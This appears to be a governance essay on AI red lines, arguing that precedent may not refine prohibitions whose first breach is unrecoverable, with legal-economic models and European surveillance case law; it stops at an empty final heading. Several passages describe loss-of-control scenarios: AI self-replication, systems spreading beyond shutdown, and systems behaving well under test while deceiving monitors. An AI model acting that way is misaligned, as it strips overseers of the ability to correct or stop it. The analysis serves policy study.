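# Irreversible First Breaches and the Limits of Learning AI Red Lines from Precedent

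## Red lines, precedent and breaches that cannot be undone

An AI red line prohibits a use of artificial intelligence, or a behaviour of an AI system, regardless of the expected benefit, whereas most regulation weighs risks against benefits. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, traces the idea partly to arms control, where treaties ban chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines outright. The gravest of the proposed AI red lines concern mass killing, for instance with a pathogen that an AI system helped to design, and loss of control. In a loss of control, people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, or can do so only by accepting extreme losses.

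Courts and regulators usually work out what a prohibition means by applying it to past events. They may not be able to do this with AI red lines, because the first clear breach of one might leave nobody able to apply it.

### Uses, behaviours and the Global Call

Proposals for red lines come in two kinds. Use red lines limit what people may do with AI, such as mass biometric surveillance, while behaviour red lines limit what an AI system may do, whether or not a person asked for it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gives the example of an AI agent that could carry out a legitimate request more easily by spying through webcams but must not do so, however useful the result. Weapons of mass destruction fall under both kinds, since a person who builds one with AI breaches a use red line and the system that supplies the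 instructions breaches a behaviour red line.

The two kinds also call for different enforcement. The World Economic Forum group explains that authorities would typically police uses after the fact, with penalties, as they do other human conduct. For behaviours, they might add requirements that apply before release, such as licensing, certification or a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for its purpose). Penalties after the fact produce many judged cases that can serve as precedent, but a licensing regime that works yields test results and very few breaches.

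The main campaign for such lines is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, managed by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, a non-profit. It began on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, with more than 200 prominent signatories, and now has over 300, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state. It asks governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, and to make them operational, with robust enforcement. The campaign offers examples (no AI authority over nuclear launches, no self-replication without explicit human authorisation, no systems that people cannot immediately terminate) but endorses no particular line, and it leaves the exact definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. It wants those talks to produce codification in advance, which means writing the precise content of a prohibition before anyone has breached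 it.

The deadline will almost certainly pass without an agreement. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI systems and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But that same month, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any global scheme to control AI (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking member states to develop a framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

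### How cases make a vague rule precise

Codification in advance is not how most legal lines acquired their detail. Take the duty to drive with reasonable care. The phrase does not tell anyone how fast to go in fog. Suppose a driver keeps to the speed limit on a foggy road, hits a cyclist, and a court finds the driver careless. The next driver slows down but has a broken headlamp, and the court must decide whether the first ruling covers that too. After enough such decisions, drivers and their insurers can predict fairly well what reasonable care requires in fog, although no legislator ever wrote it down. This is case-by-case development: rulings on actual events make a vague prohibition precise, and each ruling guides the later ones. (Legal theorists call the vague starting point a standard and the precise product a rule.)

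AI red lines start out vague as well. In March 2024, scientists from several countries met in Beijing and issued the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of its five lines forbids an AI system to "unduly increase its power and influence". "Unduly" leaves the limit open to interpretation, as "reasonable" does in driving law. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, raises the question of whether a persuasive answer would count, or acquiring more computing power for a harmless task. It tries a tighter wording that covers any action giving the system a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future. That helps, but someone still has to decide what "substantially" means. The article proposes to mark out what is definitely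 acceptable and what is definitely unacceptable, then shrink the grey area between them through analysis and case studies. It does not explain where the case studies would come from if nobody has yet breached the line.

Defining a red line precisely without cases to learn from also has drawbacks. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), participants described a specification problem in which the more exactly one defines a threshold, say as a score on a particular test, the further it drifts from the risk it was supposed to capture. Some also feared that lines drawn too early would hold back useful work. Courts can correct a badly drawn driving rule after an unusual accident exposes the flaw, but a red line against catastrophe is meant to prevent the very accident that would expose its flaws.

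### Irreparable harm and unrecoverable breaches

An irreparable harm is one that nobody can undo for the victim. Deaths in road accidents are irreparable, but society and its courts continue to function, and people use what they learn from the accidents to improve traffic law. An unrecoverable breach is one that leaves the community that set the line unable to judge the breach, enforce the line or redraw it. Any breach short of that is a survivable breach. The term describes only the community's condition, so a survivable breach may still kill millions of people.

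Writing on red lines often uses the word "irreversible" for both. Zeng, Guan and colleagues come closer to separating them in *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*. They rate a risk by the share of humanity affected, how badly those people are harmed, and its "persistency", the time needed to return to normal afterwards. Persistency is still not quite the right measure, because a country may be able to hold trials even when it is decades from normal life.

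The clearest treatment is Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026). It starts from the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Its taxonomy first separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from those where it is impossible.

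Where regaining control is extremely costly, people can still contain the system by cutting off what it runs on, which may mean data centres, networks, robots, factories or electricity. They then make sure it cannot restart when the power returns, and rebuild. At the top of Gruetzemacher's scale, containment means an emergency shutdown of power and production, which he expects would harm billions of people through lost medical care, food and water. He still counts this as recoverable, and wants the recovery to include learning lessons for the next incident.

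He plans no response for cases where regaining control is impossible, because there would be nothing to respond with, so all the useful work comes beforehand. He adds that such cases need not end in extinction. People might live on, marginalised, in an order they could never again change.

So the death toll of a breach does not reliably show whether the legal order will survive it. Suppose a group uses an AI system to design a pathogen and five million people die. Parliaments would still sit, prosecutors could charge the group's members, an inquiry could establish what the system had supplied, and legislators could redraw the line in light of the findings. Suppose instead that an AI system has spread through the infrastructure on which governments depend and that no one can switch it off. Perhaps nobody has died. A court might even convene and declare the line breached, but it could not enforce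 the ruling. The contrast has limits, because a bad enough pandemic would bring down courts too, and Gruetzemacher observes that AI takeover scenarios commonly involve engineered pathogens.

### The argument and its disputed premises

With these terms the case against learning red lines from precedent is short.

1. Precedent makes a vague prohibition precise only when several actual breaches, or alleged breaches, come before a body that judges them.
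2. Judging a breach, and holding later actors to the ruling, requires a community that has survived the breach with its power to judge intact.
3. The first clear breach of some AI red lines may end that power.
4. Therefore nobody can learn where those lines run from breaches of those same lines, or at least nobody can plan on it.

The first premise is a fairly safe description of how precedent works, though "several" is loose, since one shocking case sometimes settles a great deal. The second is nearly true by definition. The one complication is that the judges can come from outside, as at Nuremberg, where the Allied powers tried the leaders of a state that would never have tried them itself. After a worldwide loss of control, there would be no outsiders to act as judges.

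Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, expect loss of control to emerge gradually. They propose warning levels from 0 to 5. The scale starts at normal operation and rises through signs seen only in research, then isolated and later widespread incidents in deployed systems. At the last level, corrective measures no longer work. If they are right, regulators would have many smaller events to judge before that point. But gradual onset could also make matters worse. Gruetzemacher describes a "slow capture" in which people come to depend on AI systems over years while their own skills and their oversight decay. No court could identify the day of the breach, and the institutions that should be judging the early cases would be losing the ability to judge them as they arose.

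Some of the disagreement is about what "loss of control" means. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found in *The Loss of Control Playbook* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not treat it as necessarily irreversible, while the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report and several other documents describe it as leaving no clear path back. They distinguish three degrees: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and includes human extinction. The first breach of a red line covering all three would very likely be mild, and a regulator could still judge it afterwards.

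The same holds for lines drawn at a step on the way to disaster. The IDAIS statement says that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval. A system that copies itself onto one unauthorised server has crossed that line, but an engineer can delete the copy. The third premise is therefore strongest for a line drawn at the catastrophe itself and weak for lines drawn well before it. It also weakens whenever engineers make an otherwise unrecoverable breach survivable. Gruetzemacher argues that they can move scenarios from "impossible" to "extremely costly", for example by building robots that stop working unless human-controlled equipment regularly reauthorises them, or by keeping a physical shut-off for power stations that no software can bypass.

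None of this refutes the premise that the first clear breach may be unrecoverable. Its defenders need to show only that nobody can rule out a catastrophe and that nobody would get a second attempt, not that the catastrophe would be sudden or likely. That is enough to support the weaker form of the conclusion, that a society should not plan on learning where the red lines are by watching someone cross them.

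The conclusion also leaves other sources to learn from. A near miss is an event that could have caused the forbidden harm but did not. A staged breach is a test that gives an AI system the chance to cross a line where no real harm can follow. A hypothetical case is an imagined event, described in enough detail that people can judge which side of a line it falls on. Legislators can also write an upstream prohibition, a rule against a step that precedes the harm, such as possession, testing or failure to contain, and then judge breaches of that rule. Survivable AI incidents, a number of which occurred in 2026, are another source.

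### Acting before an incident, or learning from incidents

When the Global Call began, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, director of the French Center for AI Safety, said that the campaign wanted governments to head off huge and perhaps irreversible dangers in advance, instead of responding to a disaster (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025). The historian Yuval Noah Harari, a signatory, warns on the campaign's site that people may get no chance to learn from their mistakes with AI. The article on the OECD's site argues that fines and prison terms cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control, so developers must prove beforehand that their systems will stay within the line, as the operators of nuclear plants must. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise calls for prohibitions to be enforced before an action,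 by a monitor that can allow, hold or stop it, rather than through punishment after an incident.

On 4 December 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines behind closed doors in London at the Athens Roundtable, an annual meeting on AI and the rule of law. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, The Future Society's record of the session, argues that incident monitoring supplies the evidence needed to identify, refine and enforce red lines. According to the report, nobody can list in advance every unacceptable outcome of a general-purpose technology, so patterns of incidents and near misses will show where new lines are needed. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, several participants wanted to go further toward case law by having international courts extend the existing treaties to AI through their rulings.

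These camps overlap, since The Future Society helps run the campaign and wrote the Athens report. Someone can consistently want a line in place before any disaster and want to refine it later using small incidents. These aims are harder to reconcile when the incident record is thin or misleading, as the Athens report suggests it is for loss of control. Participants noted that a system may behave well under test while pursuing other goals, so that monitors miss the violation, and that once a system can deceive people effectively, the time left to intervene could quickly vanish. In the discussion of manipulation, several participants objected to the industry's demand for "quantifiable evidence" before anyone acts, because some harms would then never be addressed. The same objection would apply to a government that waited for incidents before deciding where to draw the loss-of-control line.

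## Theory: how law learns from cases, and what irreversibility changes

A government that waits for incidents before it draws a line lets whoever judges those incidents decide what the line prohibits. Legal economists have studied this choice for ordinary laws, where waiting is often sensible, but their reasons for waiting depend on the breach being survivable.

### When a law gets its content

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when they get their content. A rule such as a speed limit has its content before anyone acts, while a standard such as "reasonable care" gets its content afterwards, when a court applies the phrase to what a driver has already done.

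Rules usually take more effort to write than standards because the lawmaker has to work out answers for situations that may never arise. Standards take more effort to apply because everyone who wants to comply must guess how a court would decide, and the court must then work out the answer itself. Which takes less effort overall depends largely on how often people engage in the conduct. Suppose a regulator needs 1,000 hours to write a precise rule and 100 hours to write a vague standard, and each person who applies the law spends one hour on the rule or ten on the standard. The rule takes 900 more hours to write but saves nine hours per application, so it takes less total time after 100 applications.

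Precedent gradually turns a standard into a rule, as in the fog cases. The lawmaker puts off writing the rule until someone's conduct prompts it, so the first driver has to manage without guidance.

By this reasoning, a red line against mass killing with AI should stay vague. If breaches come once in a generation or never, a legislature that spends years on definitions wastes most of the effort. It would do better to forbid "catastrophic misuse" and let a court fill in the details if a breach ever occurs.

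One weakness in that argument is that a line can be applied often even if it is rarely breached. A developer applies the line every time it decides whether to train a system, release it or connect it to a laboratory, and developers may do so thousands of times without a breach. The costs Kaplow describes arise in each of those decisions. He also expected people to comply more closely with a law when they can find out cheaply what it means.

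Irreversibility is the bigger difficulty. A standard relies on a court to decide later what it requires, and after an unrecoverable breach no court is left to do so. Suppose that vagueness adds one chance in 10,000 that some developer misreads the line and causes a loss equal to a billion hours of work. The expected loss is 100,000 hours, while the regulator saved only 900 by not writing the rule. Rarity alone favours a standard, but the size and permanence of the harm can favour a rule by a far larger margin.

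This does not make the rule easier to write, and a precise threshold may still become a poor proxy for the risk it was meant to capture.

### Penalties that nobody can collect

Drivers slow down in fog partly because a court might make them pay for an accident. Law that develops case by case relies on this fear of liability to prevent harm, because courts rule only after the harm has happened. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed why liability deters less when the harm exceeds what the wrongdoer owns. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as though it cost $30,000, because a court cannot take more than that.

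Shavell's larger example is an electric utility with assets of $100 million that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. Suppose, for illustration, that an accident would cost $5 billion and that a $10 million safety system would cut the chance of one from 1% to 0.5%. The system would save the public $25 million in expected losses, so the utility ought to install it. But the utility can lose only its $100 million, so the system would save it just $500,000 in expected losses, and it will build the plant without the system.

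Shavell found that the problem is less severe under a negligence rule, under which a careful firm owes nothing. Installing the system would then free the utility from all liability, saving it $1 million. That doubles the utility's incentive to install the system, but the incentive is still only a tenth of the system's price.

Insurance does not reliably fill the gap either. In Shavell's example, the person with $30,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell proved that people with few enough assets will buy no cover, even if they dislike risk. When insurers cannot observe how careful a client is, cover may even make the client more careless.

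The biggest AI developers are much richer than this utility, but the damages from a pandemic that killed millions would exceed their assets too. After an unrecoverable breach, the cap on payment hardly matters, because nobody could sue. A developer's directors have their own reason to avoid a catastrophe that would kill or disempower them along with everyone else, but that reason reflects only their own potential losses, and they may think the risk is lower than outsiders do. Courts could also award punitive damages for near misses, when plaintiffs can still collect from the developer.

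Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) gives four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether wrongdoers can pay for the harm, whether they might escape suit, administrative costs, and whether the authorities or the private parties know more about the risk. Regulation tends to fail on the last of these. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, from the same year, Shavell assumed that regulators know too little about risks to set the right level of safety, and found that using both methods is generally better than using either alone. That is a good argument for keeping the courts involved when breaches are survivable, but liability adds nothing against an unrecoverable breach, so prevention depends entirely on a regulator who may be badly informed.

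### How many precedents a society can expect

Suppose a society decides to learn from breaches anyway. Let *q* be the chance that any one breach is unrecoverable, and assume for now that *q* is the same for every breach and that the outcomes are independent. The society then survives one breach with probability 1 − *q*, and *k* breaches with probability (1 − *q*)^*k*.

The average number survived before the first unrecoverable breach comes from adding the chance of surviving at least one, the chance of surviving at least two, and so on:

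(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*)² + (1 − *q*)³ + … = (1 − *q*)/*q*

| Chance that a breach is unrecoverable (*q*) | Chance of surviving five breaches | Average number survived before the first unrecoverable one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 95% | 99 |
| 0.1 | 59% | 9 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 1 |

At *q* = 0.01, precedents look plentiful. At 0.1, the average of nine might still seem enough to build some case law, but a society trying to collect just five would have a 41% chance of suffering an irreversible breach first. The average also slightly overstates the society's prospects, because a few long runs raise it. About half the time, the society would survive six breaches or fewer.

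Holding *q* constant is a simplification, because if AI systems become more capable from one breach to the next, each breach may be harder to recover from than the last. If *q* starts at 0.01 and doubles with each breach, the chance of surviving five breaches is 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.96 × 0.92 × 0.84, or about 72%, compared with 95% if *q* stays at 0.01. The chance of surviving seven is 18%, and surviving an eighth is impossible because doubling would take *q* past 1. The average number of survived breaches falls from 99 to about five.

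Learning might instead lower *q*, as precedents are meant to. If *q* starts at 0.1 and each ruling halves it, the society has an 82% chance of surviving five breaches, well above the 59% it would have if *q* stayed at 0.1, and its chance never drops below about 81% however many follow. But more than three-quarters of the remaining risk comes from the first two breaches, because no precedent exists to make the first one safer and only one ruling precedes the second.

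The formula also doesn't account for survived breaches that go unnoticed or end in a settlement or a cover-up, so there will be fewer rulings than breaches. But courts also learn from accusations that fail. If prosecutors accuse a developer of letting a system gain "undue" power and a court clears the developer, the case helps locate the line even though the developer didn't cross it. The formula also ignores the harm done by survivable breaches, some of which could kill millions. Because *q* differs for each red line, the calculation is discouraging only for lines drawn at or near the catastrophe.

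### What survivors can infer from having survived

Nobody knows *q*, the probability that a breach is unrecoverable, and a society cannot estimate it by counting the unrecoverable breaches in its own record. Any society still able to check its record will find none, so after five breaches the observed rate is zero whether *q* is 0.01 or 0.5. If *q* is above zero, the observed rate understates it.

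Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) studied this effect for natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow*, named for the histories that no survivor can observe. Their main example is how often disasters strike. If half of 1,000 worlds suffer a huge volcanic eruption in some period, and people survive an eruption one time in ten, then people remain in 50 of the 500 stricken worlds and in all 500 of the others. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, one in eleven, find an eruption in their past, although the true chance was one in two. If they took their own past as typical, they would underestimate the chance by a factor of 5.5. The gap widens as the disaster gets deadlier, and for events that would certainly wipe out humanity, *Anthropic Shadow* puts no confidence in historical estimates.

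Their treatment of repeated disasters contains the same factor as the calculation above, (1 − *q*)^*k*, with β in place of *q*. The result is more reassuring there, because the more disasters a population has lived through, the less likely it is that such disasters are usually fatal.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow creates no special bias, because what people should believe depends on their evidence, which includes their own survival. If the volcanic worlds run for 20 periods instead of one, about six in a million still have people at the end where the chance of an eruption in each period is one in two. Where it is one in eleven, about 18% do. If both kinds of world were equally common at the start, a surviving population that finds few eruptions in its past almost certainly lives in the safer kind.

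Thomas also imagines a Martian who reads Earth's geological record. No eruption on Earth could have prevented her existence, so she can estimate the eruption rate directly from the observed frequency. Someone on Earth who knows the same facts has no reason to reach a different answer. On Thomas's analysis, the 5.5 comes from neglecting a base rate. It describes what survivors would see if the chance were known to be one half, and the mistake is to use it to infer the chance from what survivors see.

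His argument looks right, although it depends on a disputed principle about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. But it should not reassure a society with a short record much. Thomas accepts that a count of zero will probably be an underestimate, because a coin that has landed tails 1,000 times may still have some small chance of heads. Five survived breaches are a much shorter run. If *q* were as high as 0.45, a society would get through five breaches about 5% of the time, so by the usual statistical convention the record barely excludes even that value. Excluding a *q* of 0.01 in the same way would take about 300 survived breaches. Engineers with short accident records try to improve their estimates by counting near misses too.

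Those 300 breaches would also have to resemble the next one. Surviving several incidents with weaker AI systems is evidence about those systems, and the doubling example shows how quickly a good record can go out of date.

### The value of waiting

If learning from breaches does so much harm, a legislature might forbid an activity for a time and learn about it by other means. Environmental economists worked out the value of such a delay in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and separately the French economist Claude Henry, considered developments that destroy a natural site for good. If people will know more later about what the site is worth, preserving it now has a value beyond this year's enjoyment of it, called the option value, because they can still choose to build. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy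 will generally restrict development to some extent.

A simple example has two periods. An activity yields 10 per period if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it yields nothing and causes a single loss of 1,000. Waiting one period reveals whether the activity is safe.

- **Permit now:** 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −82.
- **Wait, then permit only if safe:** 0.9 × 10 = 9.

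Waiting gives up the first period's benefit and avoids the danger entirely. Now suppose the danger would cause a loss of only 20, because somebody can stop the activity once the harm appears. Permitting at once is then worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, which is more than the 9 from waiting. The probability of danger is 10% in both versions. The two policies are equally good when the loss is 90.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a definition that separates the value of learning from the value of caution in general. Work out what the delayed choice is worth if the decision-maker learns the truth before making it, then subtract what it is worth if she has to choose on today's averages:

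option value = E[max(permit, forbid)] − max(E[permit], E[forbid])

In the first version, someone who had waited but learned nothing would expect 9 − 100 = −91 from permitting the activity, so she would keep forbidding it and get 0. Learning raises that to 9, so the option value is 9. In the milder version, she would permit the activity anyway and expect 9 − 2 = 7, so the option value is only 2, which is too little to justify losing a period.

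Waiting therefore has option value only if somebody learns something in the meantime, as Fisher stresses. The OECD likewise lists the opportunity to gather new information as a necessary element, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that when the choice is between developing fully and not at all, the option value cannot exceed the value of information in the decision as a whole.

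A moratorium on AI resembles the first example if research continues during the ban and can reveal whether a class of systems is controllable. If the ban also stops the only research that could settle the question, it is worth 0, which is still far better than −82. But the "pause" is then a permanent ban on something that is harmless nine times out of ten, and its supporters should defend it as one.

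The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). He argued that when a harm is irreversible and knowledge is improving, regulators should be willing to pay a premium to keep their choices open, much as an investor pays for a stock option. The size of the premium depends on what they expect to learn and on what would be lost by waiting.

### Trial and error, and precaution on every side

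The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that people who want safety in advance misunderstand how safety comes about. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) wrote, "Without error there is no learning." He argued that first models are rarely reliable, and that later ones are safer because people found the faults in the early ones. Anyone who must know how a thing will turn out before trying it can never try anything new, and he wrote that the steam engine would not have survived that test. He preferred resilience, the capacity to overcome harms after they occur, to trying to anticipate them all.

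AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, used his argument against California's Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. In AEI's view, the bill assumed that a government committee could choose the proper safety measures.

This is a serious objection to a broad system of advance permission, but it has less force against a few red lines. Wildavsky himself wanted a balance between anticipation and resilience, and he would have guarded in advance against "only the most likely or most dangerous" evils. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Trial and error works when the errors are small enough to recover from, as they are in the version of the example where the loss from the danger is 20.

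A follower of Wildavsky could reply that trials should be small. Suppose the only way to find out whether the activity is dangerous is to run it for one period at a hundredth of full scale. If the harm shrinks in proportion, the trial risks a loss of 10 instead of 1,000, and the policy of trying first and expanding later is worth 0.9 × 10.1 − 0.1 × 10, or about 8, which is nearly as good as learning without risking any harm. But if the small trial can still cause the full loss, as a single leaked pathogen or a self-spreading program might, the same policy is worth about −91. For the gravest red lines, the dispute with Wildavsky depends on whether harm shrinks with the size of the trial.

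He also raised an objection that defenders of codifying rules in advance cannot easily answer: "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." The evils people can imagine are endless compared with those that have happened, and guarding against all of them would use up the resources needed for the one nobody imagined. So somebody has to choose a short list without the evidence that would normally justify the choice.

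Sunstein raised a related objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005), even though he accepted option value. A strong precautionary principle, which forbids any activity that might cause serious harm, forbids everything, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. The principle seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

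The two-period example illustrates his point. Suppose that the activity, if it is safe, would also avert a separate disaster in the first period, such as an epidemic that an AI-designed drug could end. Once the averted loss exceeds about 101, permitting the activity immediately is better than waiting, even with the 10% chance of losing 1,000. Deaths during the delay are irreparable too. A red line meant to hold whatever the expected benefit excludes this comparison by definition, so the comparison has to be made before the line is drawn. The case for such a line is strongest where the forbidden act has few benefits that people could not get another way. A ban on helping someone build a pathogen for mass killing easily meets that condition, but a ban on any system that might conceivably escape control would not, since it could cover a great many useful systems.

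Sunstein accepted precaution against catastrophe but wanted it confined to the worst harms and weighed against its costs. That position allows a short list of red lines but not a general presumption against new AI.

### What a judge learns from the case in front of her

The discussion so far has assumed that a precedent improves the law, provided society survives long enough to get one. Schauer doubted this in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*. Oliver Wendell Holmes had praised deciding the case first and the principle afterwards. But a judge who works this way sees one set of facts, while the principle she announces will govern many others. If her case is unlike most of those, the principle will fit them badly. Holmes had conceded that the drama of great cases and hard cases distorts judgment. Schauer thought that ordinary cases can distort it too, simply because they are the ones in front of the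 judge.

Common lawyers reasonably reply that a real dispute brings out facts that nobody drafting in the abstract would have considered. Later cases can also correct an early mistake. Driving accidents produce enough cases for the oddities of each to average out, but five breaches may not, and a single shocking one could set the law for decades.

For red lines, the distortion would also run in a predictable direction, because courts only hear cases about breaches they survive. Judges might see a system that engineers managed to switch off, or a pathogen that killed its maker before it spread. From such cases, they could learn to ask how fast the engineers reacted or how carefully the laboratory stored its samples. Those questions are sensible for breaches that people can contain, but a red line based on them could still miss a system that conceals what it is doing until nobody can switch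 it off, because no court would ever have heard that case.

Legislators who write the line in advance escape this bias, but they have vivid examples of their own, including the latest disaster in the news and the plots of films. Schauer's argument weakens the assumption that a line drawn from real breaches would have been much better than theirs, though it doesn't show that they will draw the line well.

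## Judged breaches: how human-rights limits on AI uses accumulate cases

For many uses of AI, nearly all breaches are survivable, so a court misses very little by hearing only those. European judges have ruled on several such uses since 2020, and each ruling has made a vague limit on surveillance or automated decisions somewhat more precise.

Much of this case law concerns Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life. A public authority may interfere with it only "in accordance with the law" and where "necessary in a democratic society". Like "reasonable care", those phrases do not specify where a police force may point a camera.

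### Four rulings between 2020 and 2023

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for possible welfare or tax fraud by linking records on work, tax, housing, fines and much else. A risk model awarded points for suspicious patterns. Anyone who scored above a threshold could become the subject of a "risk report", which officials could keep for two years. The law did not require them to tell that person. A coalition of civil-society groups and two individuals sued in March 2018, and the groups won on 5 February 2020.

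The Hague District Court, in *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to intrude on private life. But the state kept the risk indicators and the workings of the model secret, so the judges could not check whether the system selected people for sound reasons or was biased against poor people and immigrants. The government had used it only in neighbourhoods that it labelled problem districts. Because the judges could not make these checks and the legislation lacked safeguards to make up for that, they held that it did not bind the groups that sued or the people they represented. They did not need to find that SyRI had wrongly accused anyone. Philip Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, said in a statement published by Scoop as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts*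 (2020) that the decision set a strong precedent for other courts.

The second ruling came six months later, in Britain. South Wales Police had used live facial recognition on about 50 occasions between May 2017 and April 2019, comparing passers-by with a watchlist of 400 to 800 people. The cameras may have scanned 500,000 faces. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near them twice, brought a claim. He was not on a watchlist, so the software would have deleted his image almost at once. A lower court dismissed the claim in September 2019.

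On 11 August 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled for Bridges on three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). Individual officers had too much freedom to decide where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The police had also written a deficient data protection assessment and had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex, although the judges saw no clear evidence that it was. Bridges lost on proportionality because the judges thought the potential benefits were great and the effect on him was minor. The police could therefore use the cameras again once they had set clearer limits on locations and watchlists. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, describes this as the first successful legal challenge to the technology.

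The third case began in Moscow on 23 August 2019, when Nikolay Glukhin rode the underground with a life-size cardboard figure of an arrested activist. Police found pictures of him on the messaging app Telegram, identified him in less than two days and arrested him at a station a week after the protest. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about €283) for failing to notify the authorities of a one-man demonstration.

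In *Glukhin v. Russia*, decided on 4 July 2023, the European Court of Human Rights held that using facial recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester over a minor offence violated Article 8. It also held that live facial recognition requires the highest level of justification. The police had left no record of using the technology, and Russian law did not require one, but the court inferred that they had used it because they identified the protester so quickly and the government offered no other explanation. The judges considered facial recognition highly intrusive but did not rule it out (Cocito, 2024), and they expressly declined to decide whether it can be justified in general.

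The fourth case depended on a different law, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. The article gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that significantly affect them. The SyRI claimants had argued that a risk report was such a decision, but the Hague judges did not rule on that question.

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after the German credit agency SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose how it had weighted her data, and said that its clients made the decisions. The lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. OQ complained to the regulator in October 2018. In *OQ v Land Hessen*, decided on 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision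 if the lender draws strongly on it. As Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, the duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the court's first chance to interpret Article 22, which had applied for five and a half years. According to the law firm Michalsons, the case then went back to a German court, which had to decide whether a national exemption allowed the scoring anyway.

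Judges also drew on earlier cases with different facts. Both the Hague court and the European Court of Human Rights relied on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, a 2008 ruling about police storage of fingerprints and DNA. That ruling placed a "special responsibility" on states that claim to be pioneers in new technology. The Hague judges acknowledged that the Netherlands claimed no such role and that SyRI was a different kind of system, but held that the Dutch state had the same responsibility. Rulings also circulated beyond the countries involved. Ukraine's judiciary published a summary, *In the case of GLUKHIN v. russia* (2023), eleven weeks after the judgment.

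None of these rulings created a red line in the strict sense, since the courts weighed the intrusion against its purpose in the three Article 8 cases, and Article 22 has exceptions. A police force can learn from such case law which safeguards it needs, but seldom that it must never do something. In Europe, legislators have made the outright bans on AI uses.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans practices including certain kinds of manipulation, social scoring and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by police in public places. The bans took effect on 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that the Commission published guidelines on the bans two days later, and that fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It also describes supervision as highly fragmented.

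The Commission could not investigate breaches or enforce the bans for another year and a half, until 2 August 2026, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The following month, Denmark's digital agency, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, announced in *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026) that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited practices. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5.

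The shortage of cases has also affected how officials think about new bans. The Act requires the European Commission to review the list every year. The first review, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), records that most of the member states consulted saw no need to change the list, and that they repeatedly said they had too little experience and too few cases to assess it. Several respondents to a public consultation wanted to ban emotion recognition in sensitive settings such as migration. The Commission saw no immediate need, because it lacked empirical evidence that the existing safeguards were inadequate. Officials were waiting for more cases, but the enforcement that would produce many of them had not started.

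### Grok and a new ban within a year

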